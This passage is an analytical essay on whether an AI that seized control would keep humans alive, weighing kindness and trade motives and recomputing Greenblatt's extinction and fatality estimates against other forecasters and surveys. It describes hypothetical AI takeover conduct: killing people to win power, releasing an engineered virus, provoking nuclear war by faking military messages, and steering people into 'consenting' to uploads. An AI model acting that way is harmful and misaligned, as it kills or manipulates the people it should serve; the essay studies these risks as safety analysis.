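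We don't know how humans look to a mind that can trade across universes, but the comparison with trees understates one difference, because people can put what they want into words. A buyer who cared would have no trouble understanding a clear refusal despite the gap in intelligence, though that gap may make the buyer less inclined to defer to it.

The critic's strongest argument was that the AI will decide what to do with people before it has built its largest computers and before it knows who the buyers are, or whether any exist. Scans keep the most options open, because the AI can offer them to both altruists and curious zookeepers, and several kinds of bidder may push up the price. The AI could rebuild the Solar System later if a buyer wanted one. It would lose only buyers who insisted that the original continue without a break, which the critic found an oddly specific thing to want.

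People themselves want an unbroken life, so a buyer who pays for humans to get what they want will care about it too, without needing any unusual taste. An AI that keeps people alive in shelters can also scan them later, and if the scan is harmless, it can sell both the scans and the people's survival. If sheltering everyone takes nine days longer than scanning them, the extra delay loses the AI about one part in 200 billion of its resources. A buyer who wanted living people would have to add only that much to what others were offering for scans. If scanning destroys the brain, the AI may have to choose between the two kinds of buyer, and the altruistic buyers would have to outbid the others.

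Greenblatt and the critic agreed that it was acceptable to resolve the status of forced uploads either way. The critic thought many people would prefer uploading once they understood the situation, and that an AI might reasonably say it knew what they would want after a month's thought. But the critic also distrusted the consent an AI might obtain, because the AI could manoeuvre people into choosing between dying, living in a basic shelter, and being uploaded with a standard of living a thousand times higher. Most would choose the upload, though with their present beliefs they would consider it closer to death than survival. Another commenter noted that many religious people, who hope their souls will live on, would rather die than be uploaded and traded to aliens for a zoo.

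### Naming the cheapest thing that satisfies the motive

These disputes suggest a practical test for any proposed motive. The test is to state the motive as exactly as possible, find the arrangement that would fully satisfy it with the fewest resources, and ask whether the people now living are alive and content in that arrangement. A commenter under Greenblatt's notes came close to this test, observing that a plush toy can satisfy a wish for a pet and suggesting that something similarly fake, requiring few resources, could perhaps satisfy an AI's wish for living humans. Here is the test applied to four motives.

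| Motive | Cheapest thing that satisfies it | Are people alive and content? |
|---|---|---|
| Liking to have humans around | A small number of imitation or idealised humans | No, they are dead |
| Wanting people's wishes to be satisfied | The same people, altered to wish for very little | Content, but many would count the change as death |
| Reluctance to kill anyone | People kept unconscious until they die of old age | Alive, but with no life to be content with |
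| Unwillingness to do to people what they refuse | Shelters good enough for them to accept, and uploads for those who agree | Yes, for the most part |

A liking for humans fails this check because it isn't directed at any particular people. It is also the motive that training seems most likely to produce by accident, since an AI's training is full of human writing and human approval, and it doesn't matter which people they come from. Limiting the motive to "the humans who exist now" rules out replacing them with imitations, but not altering them.

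A wish for satisfied people fails this check because the AI could satisfy people by changing what they want, which can be easier than giving them what they want. To pass, the AI would have to count the wishes people had before it changed them. Reluctance to kill, which an AI might have because of moral uncertainty, rules out only killing, so the AI could still take away nearly everything that makes life worthwhile.

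An unwillingness to override refusals does best because the easiest way to satisfy it is to find an arrangement people will accept. But an AI could still avoid hearing refusals, talk people out of them, or leave them with no alternative they could bear, and infants and people in comas can't refuse anything. Closing most of these loopholes would require the AI to respect the refusals people would make if it told them the truth and had not arranged their choices. That is more demanding than ordinary politeness, but much less demanding than working out everyone's extrapolated preferences.

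Payment doesn't need a separate row, because whether it passes depends on the payer's motive. A payer who likes having humans around will accept imitations, but one who won't accept people being overridden will pay only for living people or willing uploads, and will need a way to know that the AI hasn't cheated.

The test is stricter than real behaviour would be, since agents don't always choose the option that loses them the least. If shelters, scans and storage would lose an AI almost the same amount, a slight second preference would decide between them. An AI that likes having humans around, and also slightly prefers the originals, would keep the originals. A failure therefore doesn't prove that people would die, but it shows which second motive would have to be present to save them.

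Researchers could run a version of this on current systems. They could give an AI agent a fixed budget to help simulated users, let it find a change it rates as an improvement, and have some users decline it. They could then make the declined change use slightly less of the budget, or make it slightly better by the agent's own rating, and record how often the agent goes ahead anyway. An agent that stopped only when stopping lost it nothing would have the kind of concern Soares expects. One that kept respecting the refusal as the change became more attractive would be closer to Christiano's ordinary helper, at least while the users could still complain to someone.

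## Combining the judgements into a probability of survival

Greenblatt has published a guess for nearly every step, so his arithmetic is the easiest example of how the answers combine. In his notes for Redwood Research, he separates three causes of death: industrial expansion could kill people as a by-product, the AI could want them dead or changed beyond recognition, or it could kill them to gain and keep power. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort", and every figure in them is his own judgement about an unprecedented event.

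### Deaths from industrial expansion

Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a weak motive to keep people alive, either because it cares a little or because somebody would compensate it. He gives a 20% chance that such a motive would not be enough because the AI is impatient, racing its rivals or careless about minor goals. The chance that a motive exists and is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%, which he rounds to 70%.

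He also gives a 30% chance that the AI has a strong motive, worth more than a thousandth of its resources. Such a motive would probably overcome most of these obstacles, so he lowers the chance of failure from 20% to 15%. This adjustment is about the right size. If the 30% falls inside the 85% chance of any motive, roughly a third of the AIs with a motive have a strong one, and if strong motives never failed, the failure rate would drop to 13%. The chance of a sufficient motive becomes 0.85 × 0.85 = 72%, and he adds a little for AIs that don't want to expand quickly. This leaves about a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity.

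He puts the chance that expansion kills everyone at 15% and doesn't explain the figure. It equals the chance that the AI has no motive at all, in which case he expects everyone to die. If the 15% comes from there, the other 10 points cover AIs whose motive saved some people but not most. That seems optimistic, because although an impatient AI might fill a few shelters and abandon everyone else, an AI that never acted on its motive would save nobody.

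His expected fatalities from expansion are about 30%. Extinction contributes 15 points. Worlds where a large fraction of people die, but not everyone, contribute another 7, which implies that about 70% of people die in those worlds. The last 7 come from the remaining three-quarters of takeovers, where expansion kills about 9% of people on average.

### Deaths that a weak motive cannot prevent

The weak-motive argument works because sparing people from industrial expansion would delay the AI only slightly. During the struggle for power, sparing them could make the AI lose. Suppose killing half of humanity would raise an AI's chance of success from 90% to 91%. By holding back, the AI would give up a hundredth of everything it hopes to win. A motive worth a billionth would be ten million times too weak to make it do that, and even one worth a thousandth, which Greenblatt counts as strong, would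 be ten times too weak. He thinks people's survival would have to be one of the AI's top priorities to reduce these deaths much.

A weak motive also helps little against an AI that wants people dead, because the motive has to outweigh whatever the AI wants from their deaths. As already mentioned, Greenblatt guesses an 8% chance that such hostility causes many deaths and a 4% chance that it causes extinction.

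For the takeover itself, he guesses that about 25% of people would die on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. Both figures assume that expansion doesn't kill everyone. He thinks the death toll could be most of humanity or almost nobody, and that it would be higher if the AIs were weaker, since they would find it harder to win without killing people. He counts people killed by an insecure AI after its victory and by other AIs in earlier failed attempts. But an AI might need human allies for a while, which would give it a reason to kill fewer people.

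Several readers of the Redwood Research notes thought 25% too low. One commenter called killing people in order to win by far the most plausible route to extinction. The commenter argued that an AI only slightly cleverer than humanity would have to worry that people would launch missiles, sabotage it or build a rival. Once there were enough robots to keep industry going, the AI could make the rest of its plan much simpler by releasing an engineered virus. The commenter thought people would be safe from this only if a single AI became so powerful so fast that people posed no threat to it, and pointed out that Greenblatt considers such a sudden rise especially implausible.

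Greenblatt answered that human coups are surprisingly bloodless, and that avoiding bloodshed is often the plotters' best strategy. His critics replied that an AI, unlike human plotters, doesn't need a population to rule. He pointed out that rulers of mineral-rich countries need few citizens either. Another commenter answered that even those rulers avoid massacres, because sanctions would stop them from selling the minerals, whereas an AI that meant to run the world alone would have no customers to lose. The critics' argument is stronger, because plotters who show restraint usually do so because they need soldiers, workers and trading partners, and an AI with enough robots would need none of them.

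Greenblatt's argument about gradual takeovers is stronger. He notes that in *AI 2027*, a scenario that forecasters wrote about AIs slowly accumulating control, killing people at the end made almost no difference to the AIs' prospects, and killing them earlier would only have provoked a more dangerous response. He also asks how much an AI gains from killing 90% of people instead of 30%. If the gain falls off after the first few hundred million deaths, that would explain why he expects a quarter of people to die on average but gives extinction only a 5% chance. The argument assumes that the AI has time to wait, and an AI with close rivals might not. Greenblatt expects more deaths if there are many rogue AIs, because it is then more likely that at least one of them would benefit from mass killing.

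Another commenter worried that an AI could start a nuclear war by breaking into military software or faking messages between commanders. The AI would need only enough surviving robots and factories to rebuild, and each of several rival AIs would have a reason to try before the others did. Greenblatt thought a large nuclear exchange would probably kill fewer than a quarter of people, including under a billion directly, and he saw no strong argument that nuclear winter would kill far more. The commenter accepted that their information about the toll was out of date. If Greenblatt is right, a greater risk of nuclear war doesn't raise his average of 25%, but a greater risk of an engineered pandemic could raise it a lot.

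### The two totals

Adding the three chances of extinction gives 15 + 5 + 4 = 24%. This is slightly too high because it double-counts cases in which more than one cause would lead to extinction. If the causes are independent, the chance that none of them leads to extinction is 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96 ≈ 78%, so the chance of extinction is about 22%. Greenblatt's estimate is about 25%.

He then estimates that in the other 75% of takeovers about 35% of people die. He doesn't show the working, but his other figures nearly reproduce it. Where somebody survives, expansion kills about 16% of people and the struggle for power about 21%. If hostility kills 70% of people in the cases where it kills many but not all, it adds about 3%. The share who escape all three is 0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97, or 64%, so about 36% die. His total is

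expected fatalities = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 51%,

or about half. In the table, the 7% for hostility is worked out from the same assumption and is not Greenblatt's own figure.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Expected fatalities from this cause alone |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 30% |
| Hostility | 4% | 7% |
| The struggle for power | 5% | 25% |
| All three, if independent | 22% | 51% |

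If expansion killed nobody, hostility and the struggle for power would still kill about 30% of people and cause extinction about 9% of the time, on Greenblatt's figures. The weak-motive argument could not reduce the risk below that, even if every AI had a weak motive and acted on it. Greenblatt later said he imagines most deaths happening within a few years of the takeover, though complete extinction could take much longer.

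### Greenblatt's later figures

In the comments, Greenblatt split the 85% into its parts. He gave a 35% chance that the AI itself cares enough about keeping people alive to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on it. That share would be enough for a delay of about six months, several times what a one-month pause to build shelters would take. He gave a 75% chance that trade would give the AI a reason to spend as much, assuming that the AI cares about acausal trade and that nobody offers more for some other outcome.

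He also became a little more pessimistic. He now put the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity, or does something as bad as death, at about 35%, up from 25%. He gave a 25% chance to something "effectively like extinction" but didn't say whether this covered every cause or only expansion. If it covered every cause, his estimate hadn't changed since the notes. If it covered only expansion, it had risen from 15%, and the same arithmetic as before would put extinction from all causes at about 32%. The second reading fits better, because he attributed much of his change of mind to uncertainty about what counts as extinction.

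His separate guesses vary more than his totals. Elsewhere in the discussion, he put the chance that an AI would be kind enough to want people alive at roughly 50%, then said that both kindness and trade were more than 50% likely. These figures may differ from the 35% partly because he had a different degree of kindness in mind. When asked how much of his optimism came from each source, he guessed 60% from trade and 40% from the AI's own preferences.

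### How much the result depends on each guess

If kindness and trade were independent, the later figures would give a chance of at least one motive of

1 − (1 − 0.35) × (1 − 0.75) = 84%,

almost exactly the 85% in the notes. But this treats the 75% as unconditional. With the 15% failure rate, an 84% chance of a motive would leave a 29% chance of mass death from expansion, not his 35%. To get 35%, the chance of a motive has to be about 76%, which means that the two conditions on trade hold together about 85% of the time. That is high. The AI must care what happens in worlds it can never reach, or else expect to meet buyers in this one, and nobody must offer more for humans in a form they would reject. Greenblatt thinks it plausible that an AI could work out such trades before its industrial expansion killed anyone, but he admits the picture is messier if the best way to take over involves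 killing people.

His main critic in the thread put the chance that an AI is nice in the right way at no more than 25%, and the chance that it spares people for the sake of trade at no more than 10%. The critic's own guesses were lower, and only doubt about their own reasoning kept their figure for trade from falling below 1%. If the two possibilities are independent, the chance that at least one holds is at most 1 − 0.75 × 0.90, or about 33%.

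The effect on the final numbers is easy to work out if Greenblatt's other guesses stay fixed. Let *x* be the chance that the AI has at least one motive to spare people. Assume, as his figures suggest, that expansion causes extinction only when no motive exists. Then

probability of extinction ≈ 1 − 0.91*x*

expected fatalities ≈ 1 − 0.57*x*.

| Chance of at least one motive (*x*) | Where the figure comes from | Extinction | Expected fatalities |
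|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | A motive is certain | 9% | 43% |
| 84% | Greenblatt's 35% and 75%, independent | 23% | 52% |
| 78% | The same two figures, correlated as below | 29% | 55% |
| 33% | The critic's 25% and 10%, independent | 70% | 81% |
| 10% | Almost no AI has a motive | 91% | 94% |

Replacing Greenblatt's figures with the critic's ceilings triples the chance of extinction but raises expected deaths by only a little over half. Expected deaths rise less because many people die in the struggle for power, whatever the AI's attitude towards them afterwards.

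Two of the other guesses also matter. If a motive that fails saves nobody, the probability of extinction rises from 22% to 34%, but expected fatalities rise only from 51% to 54%. The death toll of the struggle for power mainly affects expected fatalities. They would rise to 74% if the struggle killed 60% of people on average instead of 25%, and fall to 38% if it killed only 5%. Studying the motives is therefore most useful for estimating the risk of extinction, but how the AI would win matters just as much for estimating one's own chance of dying.

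### Why kindness and trade are correlated

Greenblatt agreed with his critic that the two motives share "an underlying correlation". If he came to think that people, after long reflection, wouldn't care at all about rescuing other people, he would also expect fewer buyers in other worlds and less kindness in AIs. Both estimates depend on the idea that minds commonly end up caring whether weaker beings survive.

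Correlation between the motives can't by itself lower the 84% below 75%, which is the chance that trade alone supplies a motive. It falls that far only if every kind AI also has someone willing to pay it. With the critic's ceilings, the same extreme case gives 25%.

Correlation does change how far a single discovery can move the answer. As an invented example, suppose there is a two-thirds chance that caring about weaker beings comes naturally to most minds. If it does, the AI is kind with probability 50% and trade works with probability 95%. If it doesn't, the chances are 5% and 35%. These figures average out to Greenblatt's 35% and 75%, and the chance of at least one motive comes to 78%. But that 78% is an average of 98% if caring comes naturally and 38% if it doesn't. Someone who became convinced that it doesn't would end up close to the critic after changing their mind about only one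 thing. Greenblatt and his critic may disagree about both numbers mostly because they disagree about whether caring comes naturally.

### Where other estimates differ

Christiano guessed in 2023 that a takeover would kill billions of people with a probability "more like a 50% than a 99%". Later in the same thread he also used 50% for two different quantities, a person's own chance of dying and the chance that a misaligned AI kills everyone. He and Greenblatt roughly agree on the chance that billions die. Suppose the struggle for power kills billions in three takeovers out of ten, an invented figure that fits Greenblatt's average of 25%. Combined with Greenblatt's 25% for expansion and 8% for hostility, that gives about a 52% chance that billions die. Both also think that trade and similar reasoning matter more than kindness. Christiano differs mainly in attributing fewer of the deaths to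 plain indifference.

Soares never settled on a probability that people end up dead, though he wasn't sure he would go above 90%. On the formula above, a 90% chance of extinction requires *x* to be about 11%. He gets there by doubting both kindness and payment. He later conceded that AIs may often keep people and alter them, which moves some of the probability from plain death to outcomes that count as death only under some definitions. Yudkowsky, who shares his doubts about the motives, has publicly claimed near-certainty.

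A reader of the Redwood Research notes who shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions still couldn't put the chance of an AI caring "even a little bit" above 10–15%. The reader gave 1% to preferences from training, 1% to trade with humans in other branches, and 5–10% to aliens, whether the AI would meet them or not. The first figure was low because the reader thought that getting an AI to care about people in a way that still holds when a superintelligence pursues it would take great success at alignment, and that anyone who managed that probably wouldn't suffer a takeover. Christiano's point that people became kind without anyone trying to make them so also applies to this objection.

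The reader also described the sort of AI that might spare people. It loses 1 unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it can use as it likes. Killing everyone would therefore lose it 8 billion units, which the reader thought would be enough to make it slow its expansion. But a month's delay loses about 25 billion stars, worth 25 trillion units, so the AI would tolerate a delay of only about 14 minutes. The example shows how easily people overestimate a motive stated in absolute terms.

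Levin, who doubted that a rogue AI would weigh costs rationally, estimates expected fatalities of about 89% given a takeover. He expects a takeover to kill either few people or nearly everyone. People who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, so the AI would either lose or exterminate them to end the threat. Societies also tend to limit the damage until their defences fail, and then deaths jump, as when hospitals collapse in a pandemic or a defeated army leaves civilians exposed to massacre. He compares this pattern to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill a middling proportion.

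The first argument is a sound objection to Greenblatt's account, which treats people as bystanders while factories spread. If resistance leads to extermination, some deaths that he attributes to expansion result from the struggle for power, where a weak motive to spare people doesn't protect them. The comparison with aircraft is weaker because passengers all suffer the same impact, whereas eight billion people live in very different places. The great plagues of history killed large parts of populations without wiping them out, though Levin could answer that no intelligence was trying to kill the survivors.

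His 89% also depends on how he counts takeovers. He gives a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living in a kind of zoo, an 8% chance that a superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. He doesn't show how he converts these into a figure for takeovers, but the result is (29 + 4)/37, or 89%, if all of the first two groups are takeovers, none of the third are, and half of people die in the second. If 10 of the 63 points were takeovers that killed almost nobody, the figure would fall to about 70%.

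### Surveys and public warnings

Most published percentages about AI and extinction give the overall chance of disaster, which combines the chance of a takeover with what would follow it. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that there was a greater than 10% chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). That estimate is compatible with very different views about whether an AI would spare anyone. If all of the risk came through takeovers, and a quarter of takeovers ended in extinction, as Greenblatt thinks, Hubinger would have to put the chance of a takeover within the decade above 40%. If nine in ten takeovers ended in extinction, a chance of just over 11% would be enough.

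Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". That statement concerns the chance of a takeover. Christiano gave no new figure for deaths that month, so his 2023 estimate of a takeover's death toll is unchanged.

Surveys of AI researchers make the problem worse by combining extinction and loss of power in one question. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the research group AI Impacts asked researchers in December 2024 how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. A researcher who thinks a takeover has a 10% chance of happening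 should answer 10% whether she thinks it would kill everyone or nobody. AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026. About one in ten of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

The answers also depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people attending an event at Harvard, who were asked nearly the same question that AI researchers had answered in 2023. The audience's mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers. The audience had chosen to attend, the organisers had added a note about AI development going unimpeded, and AI had advanced between the two surveys. None of these differences is evidence about how an AI would treat people after a takeover.

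In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel that answered in May and June 2026 also estimated the chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median expert gave 10% if AI progressed rapidly up to 2030, and 2% if it progressed slowly. These estimates are an improvement because they cover deaths rather than loss of power, but they include catastrophes that people cause with AI and exclude takeovers that kill 10% of humanity or less.

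The survey of national-security specialists in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* comes closest to separating the risk of takeover from the risk of mass death. Of the respondents, 33% expected AI to be operating beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it. Separately, 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10 million people. Both figures are shares of respondents, so dividing one by the other wouldn't give a death rate. Ten million people is also only about an eighth of one percent of humanity, so a catastrophe of that size would fall within Levin's group of takeovers and near-misses that kill almost nobody. A survey could settle the matter by also asking each respondent what share of people they would expect to die if AIs took over.

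### Whether the number matters

Greenblatt doubts that many decisions should depend on whether someone thinks extinction after a takeover is 10% or 90% likely. He was unhappy that LessWrong's editors featured the notes, and wished there had been a better treatment to feature. One reader complained of never knowing how seriously to take such percentages and suspected that people sometimes don't know enough to give one. Another decided that believing the result wouldn't change the best strategy, because even assumptions they considered very optimistic left an unacceptable risk. Levin, whose estimate is far higher than Greenblatt's, agrees that the difference affects few decisions.

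Christiano also objects to overclaiming, but because he thought a figure like 95% was wrong. He said that "misaligned AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone" is practically as alarming. He thought losing control of the future with a 50% chance of dying was about 70% as alarming as losing it with a 90% chance, and that this difference was small compared with whether people believe a takeover could happen at all. Shulman, who made a similar point by comparison with climate activists, added that writers should take special care to check claims that suit their cause, as a forecast of certain death suits Soares's.

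A poll gives Christiano's view some support. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports that in mid-2026, 27% of 3,008 registered American voters thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% of all those polled ranked AI among their two most important issues. Raising the stated probability of death is unlikely to persuade people who already think extinction is likely and still worry more about other things, though the poll doesn't show what would persuade them.

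One participant in the 2023 thread thought Christiano's 50% might not alarm people enough. Readers of his comments about kindness might imagine that the other 50% of takeovers lead to small utopias where people live long, happy lives. That gamble could look better than stopping AI development and dying of old age. Another participant replied that a trace of kindness doesn't guarantee such a life, because the AI might also have stronger, conflicting preferences about people.

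The probability of survival matters to people who weigh the risk of a takeover against dying of old age. For someone who cares only about their own life and thinks a takeover is 30% likely, the risk of dying in one is 15% on Greenblatt's estimate and 27% on Levin's. Whether that risk is worth taking for the chance of a cure for ageing depends on their age, how much slower development would reduce the risk, and what life would be like after surviving a takeover. For someone who cares mainly about who controls the distant future, a takeover is about equally bad whichever estimate is right.

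The breakdown can also be more useful than the total for deciding what to do. Greenblatt points out that some measures could reduce the deaths from takeover attempts without preventing a takeover in the long run. Better defences against engineered pandemics are an obvious candidate. They wouldn't protect people from an indifferent AI that already ruled the world, but they could save many of the quarter of humanity who, by his estimate, would die in the struggle for power.
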